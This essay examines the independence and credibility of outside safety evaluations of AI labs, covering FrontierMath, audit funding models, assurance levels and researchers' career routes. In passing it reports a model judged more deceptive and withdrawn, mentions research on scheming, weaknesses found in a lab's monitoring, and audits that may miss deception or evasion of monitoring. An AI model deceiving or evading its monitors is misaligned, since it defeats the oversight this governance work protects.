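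The people who ran OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra were competent, since they knew the model better than an outsider could. But they worked for the company that hoped to sell it, and outsiders can't repeat the tests without knowing what they were. Someone with no ties to any lab would be independent, but their findings still wouldn't be credible if they asked a public chatbot 40 questions about viruses, mistook its refusals for ignorance and kept the questions secret. A lab could also publish every question and answer from a multiple-choice biology test and present the score as proof that its model can't help anyone make a virus. Anyone could check the score, but it wouldn't show whether the model could help someone make a virus.

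Adan and colleagues divide the subject slightly differently and add continuity, the ability to keep an assessment going over time. An evaluator may be free to publish anything but have no computing power left to test the next model when it arrives. By then, its earlier finding describes a model that few people use.

Independence matters less when a finding hurts whoever reports it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab tests a model that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The lab calls safe models safe 95% of the time, but its bias leads it to call unsafe ones safe 60% of the time. A favourable report then raises the chance that the model is safe from 50% to only 61%, while an unfavourable one raises the chance that it is unsafe to 89%. If an outside team calls safe models safe 90% of the time and unsafe ones safe 20% of the time, its favourable report raises the chance of safety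 to 82%. A biased lab's bad news can therefore be better evidence than an honest outsider's good news. For the same reason, OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.1 was more deceptive than its predecessor is easier to believe than Apollo Research's favourable finding about GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Apollo is the outsider.

This reasoning works only if the finding hurts the company. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that lab leaders warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the responsible people to build the technology. When a lab announces that a model is dangerous, investors also learn that it is powerful. Withdrawing a product the day before a developer conference is a more convincing admission than a blog post expressing concern, because the withdrawal hurts the company.

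### What can compromise independence

Letting a lab choose its evaluator can do as much damage as letting it pay the evaluator, which is the most obvious conflict of interest. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare today's arrangements with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed. A lab can shop around in the same way even if it doesn't pay its evaluators.

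A fixed fee doesn't solve the problem either, because the evaluator may want to be hired again. In other industries, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees may count as a threat to its independence. In AVERI's framework, *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) doubt that auditors of AI labs could stay below that level, since there are so few labs. An audit firm could get closer to it by also taking other kinds of clients.

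Selling the lab other services is riskier still. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. American law has since barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would apply the same rule to AI evaluators, so that a team that finds a flaw couldn't also sell the fix. This matters for small safety teams because many build tools as well as tests, and a lab that has just received bad results is an obvious customer for those tools.

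Staff who move between labs and evaluators create a harder problem, because they often know the most. Former lab employees may own shares in the company they are judging, which can be hard to sell quickly if the company is private. Current evaluators may hope for a job there. Brundage and colleagues would bar an audit's leader from directly owning shares in the audited company, require everyone else to disclose theirs, and have people wait before moving in either direction. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task under someone else's direction. This seems a sensible compromise while the field is small, since a complete ban would make evaluations more independent but much less competent.

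A lab's control over redactions affects both independence and verifiability. Even if there is a good reason for each deletion, the remaining evidence can give a more favourable impression than the whole. After Anthropic's redactions in October 2026, readers had to take much of METR's report on trust. When a company refuses to provide evidence without good reason, financial auditors count the refusal against it. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same for AI audits. A team could adopt this rule and announce it before the work starts, when announcing it can't look like retaliation.

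Most people who fund AI safety research believe that advanced AI is dangerous, and a result that supports this belief may help a team raise money. An outside team can therefore feel pressure from its funders to report alarming results, as well as pressure from the labs that give it access to report reassuring ones. These pressures won't reliably cancel out, so readers have to judge which was stronger in each case.

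### Whether access discourages criticism

Outside teams find the hope of future access the hardest conflict of interest to avoid. Researchers argued about it in 2024 after Ryan Greenblatt announced the contract with Anthropic. Greenblatt thought outsiders with employee-level access would have fewer conflicts of interest than a lab's own staff, and that the lab would have less control over how people understood the research. This seemed especially important for researchers who work on labs' safety policies, because they might later become outside evaluators.

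One reader replied that the arrangement would give Greenblatt more to lose by criticising Anthropic in future. The reader said three kinds of people might keep quiet: contractors who hope for another contract, contractors who don't want their current one to end, and evaluators who don't have access yet but want it. Since many evaluators also influence debates about AI policy, their silence could help a lab shape those debates.

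Greenblatt accepted that people who want access have a reason to criticise labs less, but pointed out that the evaluator in the last example has this reason even without signing anything. On this view, the problem comes from doing research that depends on access, and the contract adds little. The reader thought this supported the opposite conclusion, that most of the conflict remains whenever a large lab gives access to a small organisation. Having such access might also make a researcher want it more. Greenblatt still thought that having no job or equity at the lab made a substantial difference. The reader thought the disagreement was mostly a matter of intuition and probably couldn't be resolved, but wondered whether the two of them meant different things by "substantial" and "most".

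Events since then partly support both of them. As the reader had predicted, the wish to stay on good terms with labs affected both the Hugging Face report, which Greenblatt co-wrote, and METR's report on four companies. But both reports contained findings that the companies must have disliked, and it is hard to imagine an employee publishing either. Having access to a lab without being employed there seems to reduce this pressure but not remove it.

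It would help to collect what evaluators say publicly about each lab and see whether it changes after they gain or lose access there. Labs probably prefer to invite people who are already polite, so comparing people with and without access would exaggerate the effect of access. Following the same people over time would be fairer, but it still wouldn't detect criticism that someone had decided never to voice, even before they had access.

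### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of new, unpublished mathematics problems. Most would take a specialist hours, and some would take days. According to Fortune (2025), models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored a little over 25%. The result impressed people partly because an independent group had written the test and the problems were unpublished.

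On the same day, Epoch first disclosed that OpenAI had supported the project. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. After a contractor complained online in January, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the details. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except that it would get only the problems from a set of 50 that was still unfinished at the time. Epoch could test any model and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. Epoch asked for that permission before the November announcement and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. However, the contract never stopped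 Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an unnamed AI company was paying, so Epoch was itself at fault for part of the secrecy.

OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems. Critics replied that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. If it can run the test as often as it likes, it can compare many small changes to a model and keep those that raise the score. OpenAI's rivals couldn't do this with FrontierMath.

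*OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Epoch itself tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. There are plausible innocent explanations for the gap. BusinessGhana quotes Epoch as saying that the two tests may have used different sets of problems, 180 in one and 290 in the other. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early version of o3, said that the public one was a different and smaller model. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, but the undisclosed funding made people much quicker to suspect it, and Epoch's good work on the problems could do little to reassure them.

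The benchmark also fell short on competence. An audit found errors in 42% of its problems, and Epoch released a second version in June 2026. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). Models scored higher on the new version, but their ranking stayed much the same (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Keeping problems private stops models from learning the answers, but it also means few people can find mistakes, which is probably one reason so many lasted for 19 months.

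Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on the new version, with 87% on the main set. Anthropic didn't have OpenAI's access to the problems, so that access evidently didn't give OpenAI a lasting lead. FrontierMath has remained useful. Epoch now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. If Epoch had disclosed this in November 2024 and withheld the 50 solutions from the start, OpenAI's funding might have caused little trouble.

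### Evidence from other fields

Researchers in other fields have measured what happens when a company chooses and pays the people who check it. The best experiment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

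Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants they visited later polluted less. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that their incentives had been a bigger problem than their character.

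The trial is strong evidence that an audit market can go badly wrong when clients choose and pay their auditors, and that changing the incentives can fix much of the problem quickly. Because the researchers changed several things together, we can't tell how much random assignment would achieve alone. The trial also depended on a measurement that a second technician could repeat at the same chimney. Evaluators can repeat a test of whether a model answers virology questions, but they have no agreed way to measure scheming. Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants that broke the law, so accurate reports had more force than most AI evaluations do.

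Medicine has more data, but they are observational. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reported favourable results 27% more often and favourable conclusions 34% more often, and their conclusions agreed with their results less often. The usual checks for bias didn't explain the difference. If anything, sponsored studies were better at keeping participants and doctors from knowing who got which treatment.

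Companies may sponsor trials mainly when they expect a treatment to work, so these percentages don't measure bias alone, and they can't be applied to AI. But a study can follow good methods and still favour its sponsor through the choice of comparison, dose and which results to emphasise. An AI evaluation involves similar choices, such as which version of the model to test and how hard to try to get a dangerous answer. A careful methods section isn't enough to show that the lab didn't influence them.

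The closest parallel to embedded evaluation is Meta's project with 17 academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 American election. The academics took no money from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over their papers. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who followed the project as an independent observer, judged the research trustworthy in *Independence by permission* (2023) but didn't think other companies and academics should copy the arrangement. Meta's staff controlled the raw data and strongly influenced how the work proceeded, so the academics were independent only as far as Meta allowed.

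Wagner's account covers only one project and gives no figures to compare with another's, but it closely fits recent experience with labs. The Hugging Face investigators also depended on the company for their data, though they could at least read the raw transcripts they were given, while Meta's academics could not read users' raw data. Most negotiations concentrate on researchers' freedom to write their own conclusions, but that freedom is worth less if the company chooses which data they can use.

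### Changing who chooses and pays

Several proposals would take these decisions away from labs. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company put 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimated in 2025 that this would be $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay their financial auditors. The fund would choose the assessors, pay them and rotate them between companies so that none became too comfortable with one client.

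They propose that the labs' industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, start the fund and that a separate nonprofit run it. This could happen quickly because it needs no new law, but a company that disliked the results could stop contributing. Kalkar and colleagues find the same weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, enough for six years, but the board depends on Meta for more money after that.

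Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a fund that companies must pay into by law. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect the money and assign the work. The companies and the evaluators would have no say in running the fund. Similar fees already exist. American public companies must pay to support the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. Part of the fund would be a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use.

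The compulsory version is better in principle, and the evidence from Gujarat supports its main idea. But it needs legislation, and it could still fail if lawmakers didn't guarantee evaluators access. An administrator can send an evaluator to a lab, but unless lawmakers also specify what the lab must disclose, the evaluator will have to negotiate for data much as it does now.

Random assignment is also hard in practice because it needs a pool of teams that can do the same job. Anthropic has found only one organisation it is willing to give its deepest access. If a biology evaluation has two qualified candidates and one of them tested the previous model, there is little left to randomise. Random rechecking is easier. Even a small team could ask another group to choose a tenth of its tests at random, repeat them and publish any disagreement. A team that knows some of its tests will be repeated,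 but not which ones, has a reason to be careful with all of them.

### Disclosure, AEF-1 and replication

Disclosure takes almost no effort and can prevent a lot of trouble, as the FrontierMath episode shows. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest that it couldn't remove. Brundage and colleagues suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial interests, which would save readers from searching for them. But readers who know about a conflict still can't tell how much it biased the result, or whether it did, so disclosure works best alongside a way to check the result.

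AEF-1, a standard that Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote for the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. As Adan and colleagues describe it, evaluators need at least to be free to send a model any questions they like, and ideally to see its internals. They need enough time and computing power to explore and repeat tests, and they must control the scope, the methods and how they present the results. Their payment can't depend on the findings, and they have to disclose conflicts, including financial dependence on the company. People stand aside if they or their close family directly own shares in the company.

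The people who wrote AEF-1, with contributions from METR staff, come from the small community of evaluators and will be following their own rules. They had the experience to write the standard well, but they may have been too lenient about practices they rely on, such as free use of labs' models. AEF-1 also judges one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues point out that it assumes evaluators have enough access to be worth judging, which many groups outside rich countries lack. A new team can best use the standard by publishing a list of which conditions its project met and which it didn't.

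Replication checks a result regardless of the team's motives. METR tested whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers in a trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks. It then began a larger version with about 40 developers, who had completed around 300 tasks by late 2025. The larger sample can show whether the first result was a fluke, but it can't reveal a mistake in METR's assumptions about how to measure speed, because METR designed both versions. Somebody else has to repeat the work to find that kind of mistake, preferably somebody who expects a different answer.

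A team can make this easier by writing down its questions, measures and standard of success before it sees any results, and by recording the exact version of the model and all its settings. Shared methods also help. An international network of government AI institutes has written its first guidance for outside evaluators, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects it to make different evaluators' results easier to compare. Nobody outside a lab can repeat a test on a model the lab has withdrawn, which is another reason to run some of the tests on an open-weight model too.

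### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how strong a conclusion the work can support. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a supportable conclusion | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
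| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system and a little internal information | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only skilled testing brings out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to models' internals, samples of logs, interviews across the company | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its rules for this release | Problems in parts that nobody sampled, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
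| AAL-3, high | Years; full access and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company is complying even if it has been trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

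In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with a lot of investment. From AAL-3 upwards, the money would have to come from someone other than the company.

Most of METR's work with labs seems to belong at AAL-1 or between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR came close to AAL-2 in its eleven weeks at Anthropic, where it had interviews and internal data but no authority to look wherever it wanted. Nobody has yet done an evaluation that could rule out deliberate deception by a lab, so a company that says outsiders have checked its safety could still have deceived them.

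The framework also helps with what its designers call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. A lab may tightly control its public chatbot while its staff use an internal model with far more freedom. A system may pass a test and then become riskier when an engineer gives it a new tool or loosens a filter. To avoid these errors, auditors should name the version and settings their report covers and list the changes that would make its conclusions out of date.

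These levels suit large audits better than small projects. By these estimates, a team with a $200,000 grant couldn't afford even the cheapest level. The team can still produce a good test of one ability, but it shouldn't call that test an audit, and it should correct anyone who does.

### Whether evaluation gives labs undeserved legitimacy

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence think that outside evaluation does more harm than good, even when done well. They argue that finding a dangerous ability achieves little unless a law then stops the company from using the model, and that talented people have spent years on tests when they could have been working for such a law. They also think evaluation reverses the burden of proof. Because many experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, they believe companies should have to show that their work is safe. At present, companies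 carry on until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous.

They also think the evaluators' reputation protects the labs. Evaluators list the companies as partners, have often worked for them and need their permission to continue. When such an evaluator says nothing alarming, people assume things are under control. METR itself had this worry about GPT-4. Kalkar and colleagues, who want much more evaluation, partly agree. They think evaluators placed inside labs on the labs' terms are easier for the industry to capture.

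Defenders reply that lawmakers find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to carry out, but if capable evaluators already exist, a law only has to make labs use them. Defenders also compare AI with medicine, where the United States did not require drug companies to prove that their products worked until 1962, after decades of weaker rules and a public scandal. Recent legislation gives this reply some support. In May 2026, Connecticut set up a pilot programme in which the state can choose up to five expert organisations to assess AI systems. Under the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, licensed organisations would assess the largest developers every six months. It is hard to see how either could work without experienced evaluators.

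Labs have fixed flaws that outsiders found, including some that government testers discovered in ChatGPT Agent, so the critics were wrong to say that evaluations change nothing. But in the best-documented case of a lab withdrawing a planned release, the company withdrew GPT-6.1 after its own tests. Answering the critics fully would take much more evidence of outsiders stopping a release.

Their point about the burden of proof is partly a disagreement about values. People who think labs should stop until they can prove safety will see any test of the next model as a concession, while people who expect labs to continue regardless will want the tests. Both could agree that evaluators shouldn't let a lab turn "we found no evidence of danger" into "experts say it is safe". An evaluator can warn against this in the first paragraph of its report, correct it in public if the lab exaggerates, and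 say openly what it thinks the law should require. The critics have a point about any evaluator that feels unable to speak about the law because it might lose access.

### Publishing outside peer review

Safety groups publish many of their findings on their own websites or on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI. They often skip peer review, mainly because it is slow, according to Transformer. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, which Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, compares to three years in other fields. Reviewing in computer science is also unreliable, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT.

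Other reasons for not publishing in the usual places are harder to defend. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities for theirs. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they didn't know how to write the kind of paper those places publish. This may explain why university researchers who study language complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods.

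Researchers who mostly read each other's work can also share the same mistakes. One team has compared studies of scheming with experiments in the 1970s that seemed to show apes learning human language. They argue that in both cases, a close community that cared about the answer tended to read too much into ambiguous behaviour. They take the risk of scheming seriously and want better evidence for it. Their criticism is fair, but a lab could easily use it to dismiss an inconvenient finding.

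Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which also supports many of the groups that Transformer's article criticises. Publishing the article went somewhat against Transformer's own interests, which makes it a little more believable.

Peer review helps catch weak statistics, missing comparisons and claims that go beyond the data, which are common faults in fast work. It wouldn't have prevented every problem described here, because a reviewer can't rerun a test on a model that only the evaluator has seen, and rarely learns about a funder the paper doesn't disclose. Teams can publish immediately and submit the paper for review afterwards, so decisions about a new model don't have to wait. For urgent work, they can pay two specialists from outside their circle to review a draft within a week, choose at least one who doubts the conclusion, and publish both reviews with the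 report.

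## Choosing a route: criteria and worked cases

The deepest access and the most credible findings often come from different routes, so a researcher has to decide which matters more for the project. Two published attempts to match safety work to people can help, although neither addresses an individual deciding where to work.

### The Oxford Martin criteria

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* advises governments on whether a state institute, a lab or an outside team should design a given test. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues wrote the memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. The abstract mentions nine criteria, but the text lists only eight, four about the risk and four about the method.

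| Criterion | What to ask | Whom it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Who understands viruses, hacking or whatever the test is about? | Whoever has the specialists |
| Sensitive information | Does the work need classified material? | A government institute |
| Urgency | Could serious harm come soon, with no adequate test available? | Whoever is quickest |
| Incentives | Who would gain if the test missed a danger? | Government, if labs and outside teams both have poor incentives |
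| Model access | Do the designers need more than the public can get? | A lab, or a team with an agreement |
| Cost | Who can pay for experts, data and computing power? | A lab or a well-funded organisation |
| Skill with the method | Who knows how to get a model to show what it can do? | Experienced evaluators, inside or outside |
| Verifiability | Could other people tell if the test didn't work? | Outside teams, and even labs, if the answer is yes |

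A government applies these criteria in two steps. It first asks who could design the test, which depends on skills, clearances, access and money. It then asks which of those candidates would be fastest and which are independent enough, given how serious the risk is. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, the government also asks whether, and how quickly, a public body would notice that the test didn't work.

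In their memo, Thurnherr and colleagues apply this to two biology tests. The first checks whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons. Its designers may need classified information and deep access to the model, so the memo assigns the design work to government. The second is a human uplift study of whether a model helps people use information that is already public. Designing it takes specialists but no clearance, so the memo recommends funding several outside teams and perhaps requiring labs to design tests too.

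The criteria have no weights and can conflict. For example, the lab may be able to run an urgent test soonest, but it also has the strongest reason to want a good result. Some of the inputs are also doubtful. Uplift studies are slow and expensive, but the memo assumes that one would be fairly cheap because it involves no long technical process.

A researcher can use the criteria in reverse, starting with their own skills and looking for a test that fits. A virologist who has never trained a model has the rarest skill for the uplift study, but would need a lot of help with a test that requires white-box access. According to the memo, designing a test can also take less access than running it. A virologist can write questions that work on any model, and a lab or government institute can run them on an unreleased one. This doesn't work if the testers have to adapt their prompts to each model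 as they go.

### What to leave to outsiders

In a 2026 LessWrong essay about safety work outside the leading labs, one writer guesses that a lab's own staff are 3 to 100 times as productive as outsiders at reducing the risks from that lab, if its leaders make sensible decisions. The writer attributes this to the access, computing power and influence that usually come with a lab job. Anyone who mainly wants to make such a lab safer should therefore probably join it.

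The writer thinks several other tasks are better left to outsiders. If employees test a model for dangerous abilities, people may suspect them of hiding the results to avoid regulation or exaggerating them to create hype. Employees are also less free to speak to governments and the public. Outsiders can offer a method to every lab. The writer guesses that research done inside a lab loses about 20% of its value because it is harder for other labs to adopt. Outsiders may also do relatively well at work that AI can't yet speed up much, such as thinking through how a catastrophe might happen, because employees' access to better models helps them less there.

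These figures are the writer's impressions, not measurements. The essay also divides 100% among its reasons for valuing outsiders, and the ranking of those reasons is more useful than the exact percentages. About a third of the total concerns labs with only 10 to 30 safety-minded employees, and just 4% concerns reducing the risks from well-run labs.

An estimate that employees are 3 to 100 times as productive as outsiders is too wide to settle anyone's choice. If an employee is three times as productive but helps only one lab, an outsider whose work helps four labs does slightly more good. If the employee is 100 times as productive, the outsider can't help enough labs to make up the difference. The range is also little evidence of what one extra employee would add.

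Most of the writer's reasons concern access rather than employment, which weakens the case for taking a job. The researchers from METR and Redwood who spent three weeks at OpenAI found new weaknesses in its monitoring without joining its staff. *Let's have more partial insiders*, another LessWrong essay, suggests listing what a project needs from a lab, such as training data or higher query limits, and then asking how an outsider could get each item. Labs already give different employees different access, so they could do the same for outsiders, although this would make security harder.

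Some people also think outsiders should avoid any subject that labs already study. One researcher who wanted to build an outside organisation for automating safety research replied that nobody says this about interpretability or evaluations, which groups inside and outside labs both study. That reply is good if the outside group will share its tools with people a lab wouldn't help, but weaker if the work needs the newest models and a lot of computing power from the first day.

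### Five questions for choosing a route

A researcher can answer these questions in an afternoon, and it helps to do so before talking to anyone who might offer a job or a grant.

1. What is the least access that would support the claim? This rules out some routes immediately. If public access is enough, a lab's permission is a convenience and shouldn't shape the plan.
2. Who has to act on the result? The answer should be a particular team or office, because "the AI industry" can't change anything. If engineers at a lab have to rewrite their training code, the project needs an employee or a firm ally among them.
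3. Who has to believe it? A lab's managers may trust their own staff more than a stranger, while a regulator will usually prefer the stranger.
4. How fast does the result lose value? A warning about next month's release is worth little in three months, but a method for detecting lies may last for years. The answer also depends on how soon someone expects very powerful AI. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect it within two years may feel they can't stand around writing.
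5. What happens if the host says no? The host is the employer for a member of staff, and the lab that grants access for an outside team. If a refusal would end the project, the researcher needs a written commitment or a smaller version that can go ahead without the host.

Sometimes a project needs action from people inside the lab but also has to convince people outside it. Splitting the project is then often best. An employee can fix the problem while an outside team reports on whether the fix works.

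### A biology test that runs on public access

Suppose a biologist wants to test whether public chatbots can help a beginner troubleshoot a failed virology experiment. Thurnherr and colleagues give troubleshooting as an example of an ability that researchers can test without a security clearance. The biologist needs only an ordinary account and can build the test on an open-weight model.

If the result is bad, labs would need to improve their safeguards, and officials might want to press them to do so. Both are more likely to take the test seriously if its author has no stake in the score. Each result will be outdated when the next model appears, but the biologist can run the same questions on the new model. A lab could close the biologist's account, but the test would still work on other companies' models.

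All of this favours starting outside a lab. The main thing a lab could add is a version of its model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and the biologist can ask for that once the test works on public models. By then the biologist will have results to show, and the lab's staff or a government institute could run the questions themselves. If they all decline, the biologist can still report what an ordinary user can get from the chatbot.

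If the best questions would themselves teach someone to do harm, or would draw on classified work, the biologist should instead take the idea to a government institute before writing the questions down anywhere else. If the biologist's real aim is to improve a lab's safeguards, working at the lab is the better route, because an employee has a much better chance of replacing a failing filter than someone who can only test it.

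### A change to training

Suppose instead that a researcher has an idea for training models to admit their own mistakes and wants labs to adopt it. The researcher can try it on an open-weight model, but only a lab can find out whether it works in full-scale training. Rough numbers help here, though the ones in this example are all invented.

Inside a lab, the researcher has a 0.9 chance of getting the access the project needs. With access, the project has a 0.6 chance of surviving a year of changing priorities, and if it survives, a 0.5 chance that the lab adopts the method. The expected number of adoptions is therefore 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27, which is the average per attempt if the researcher could repeat the attempt many times.

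The researcher has a 0.8 chance of finishing the method outside a lab and can then try to persuade four labs to adopt it. If each lab has a chance *p* of adopting the finished method, the expected number of adoptions is 0.8 × 4 × *p*, or 3.2*p*. This equals the 0.27 expected from the inside route when *p* is about 8.4%. An outsider can therefore be far less persuasive at any one lab than an employee and still expect as many adoptions in total.

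The tie moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Change to the invented figures | Expected adoptions from the inside route | Chance per lab at which the routes tie |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 8.4% |
| The inside project's chance of surviving the year falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | 0.135 | 4.2% |
| If the first lab adopts the method, each of the other three has a 20% chance of copying it | 0.43 | 13.5% |
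| The outsider's chance of finishing falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | 0.27 | 17% |
| The outsider can approach only one lab | 0.27 | 34% |

The most important factor is how many labs would listen, which may be very different for a researcher who knows people at four labs than for one who knows people at only one. Researchers can find out by asking before they write any code. The chance that the project survives inside a lab also matters, and 0.6 may be too high for an ambitious project, since OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team after ten months.

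The same calculation can be used with the LessWrong writer's estimate, although productivity and persuasion aren't the same thing. The two routes tie when an employee is about six times as likely as an outsider to get a finished method adopted at a particular lab (0.5 against 0.084). If the real advantage were only three times, the outside route would lead to 0.53 expected adoptions, against 0.27 for the inside route. If it were 100 times, the outside route would lead to only 0.016. The choice therefore depends heavily on where in that range the real advantage lies.

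Two routes with the same expected number of adoptions can also differ in how likely they are to achieve none. At the tie, the inside route has a 27% chance of at least one adoption. The outside route has about a 24% chance if the four labs decide independently. If the labs either all adopt the method or all ignore it, that chance falls to only about 7%, though success would mean adoption by all four. A researcher who thinks adoption by one careful lab would bring most of the benefit should prefer the inside route when the labs' decisions are linked this way.

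The sum leaves out credibility. Outside researchers can publish their failed experiments, which makes their successes easier to believe, while a lab may announce only that its new method works. The sum also counts all labs as equally important and leaves out what the researcher learns from the project.

This calculation also leaves out harm. A method that rewards admitting mistakes could teach a model to admit small ones and hide large ones. Suppose one harmful adoption cancels out one helpful one. Suppose also that an adopted method has a 10% chance of being harmful if the researcher tested it in a lab's full training process, but a 30% chance if they tested it only on a small open model. The break-even point then doubles to about 17%. For a risky method, this difference in harm may be the best reason to work inside a lab, or to insist that a lab test the method at full scale before using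 it.

For most people with an untested idea, the best plan is to spend two or three months trying it on an open-weight model. If it fails, they have avoided changing jobs for nothing. If it works, they can show it to all four labs and see whether any wants to adopt it, offer access or hire them.

Some changes are much easier for outsiders to hand over to a lab. Several labs publish a constitution or specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave, and Anthropic uses its own in training. Cleo Nardo argues in *Outsiders should focus on specs/constitutions (among other things)* that a lab can adopt an outsider's suggestion by pasting a short passage into a file, whereas a new training method has to be moved from open software to the lab's private systems. The lab must still train a model on the new text, but that takes the same work whoever wrote it.

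Nardo advises outsiders to draft the exact passage they want adopted, and to choose subjects the lab hasn't considered rather than try to reverse its settled judgements. Anthropic thanked outside commenters in Claude's constitution, including Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, so the route exists, though most newcomers will find it harder to get a reply. Readers of the essay pointed out that outsiders can't test their wording and get no feedback until the next model comes out. They also said that the greatest danger is a model that ignores its constitution altogether. A well-chosen passage that is easy to get adopted may therefore do less good than a training method that is hard to transfer.

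### A check that a lab follows its own policy

Suppose a lab has promised to test every new version of a model for sabotage before its own staff use it, and a researcher wants to know whether the lab keeps that promise. The evidence is inside the lab. The lab's managers would have to correct any failures, but the people who most need to believe the result are regulators, customers and the public.

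An employee could find the evidence but would struggle to convince those readers, so the researcher needs to be an embedded evaluator or an auditor with legal powers. Mowshowitz observed that none of OpenAI's November agreements allows for either role.

The researcher, not the lab, should choose which records to examine, because a sample picked by the lab could miss every violation even if it were very large. If the lab broke its rule for 5% of versions, a random sample of 30 would contain no violations about 21% of the time, and a random sample of 60 would contain none about 5% of the time.

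This project depends on the host lab more than the biology test or the training method does, because there is almost nothing to study if the lab refuses access. The researcher can still compare the lab's promises with its published test results and publish a list of the questions it declined to answer. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could negotiate access for outside teams, which would make refusing more awkward for a lab. A researcher who can wait could also help carry out the compliance audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

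A job on the lab's compliance team is a reasonable choice for someone who cares more about fixing failures than proving they happened.

### Changing route later

Few people have to choose a route permanently, so it makes sense to start with steps that are easy to undo. A pilot on public or open-weight models takes a few weeks and helps with a job application or a request for access. *Let's have more partial insiders* recommends that researchers start this way, then ask a lab to let them repeat a promising result on its own models. Greenblatt followed much the same order, beginning at Redwood and finishing at Anthropic.

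The same essay advises small groups to become known for one narrow subject, so that a lab thinks of them when it comes up, and to sort out their legal structure and security before they ask for anything. It also advises them to keep criticising labs, because people easily overestimate how much access they would lose by doing so. METR's experience fits this, but labs badly want METR's skills, so a group that is easier to replace may lose more access.

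Someone who plans to found an organisation can learn a lot by first working at a lab for a year or two. Beth Barnes and Miles Brundage both did so for longer. It is best to set an end date before starting, because leaving gets harder with time. However, according to the LessWrong post on outsiders, even a former connection to a lab might later disqualify someone from a neutral role, especially if labs become unpopular with governments or the public.

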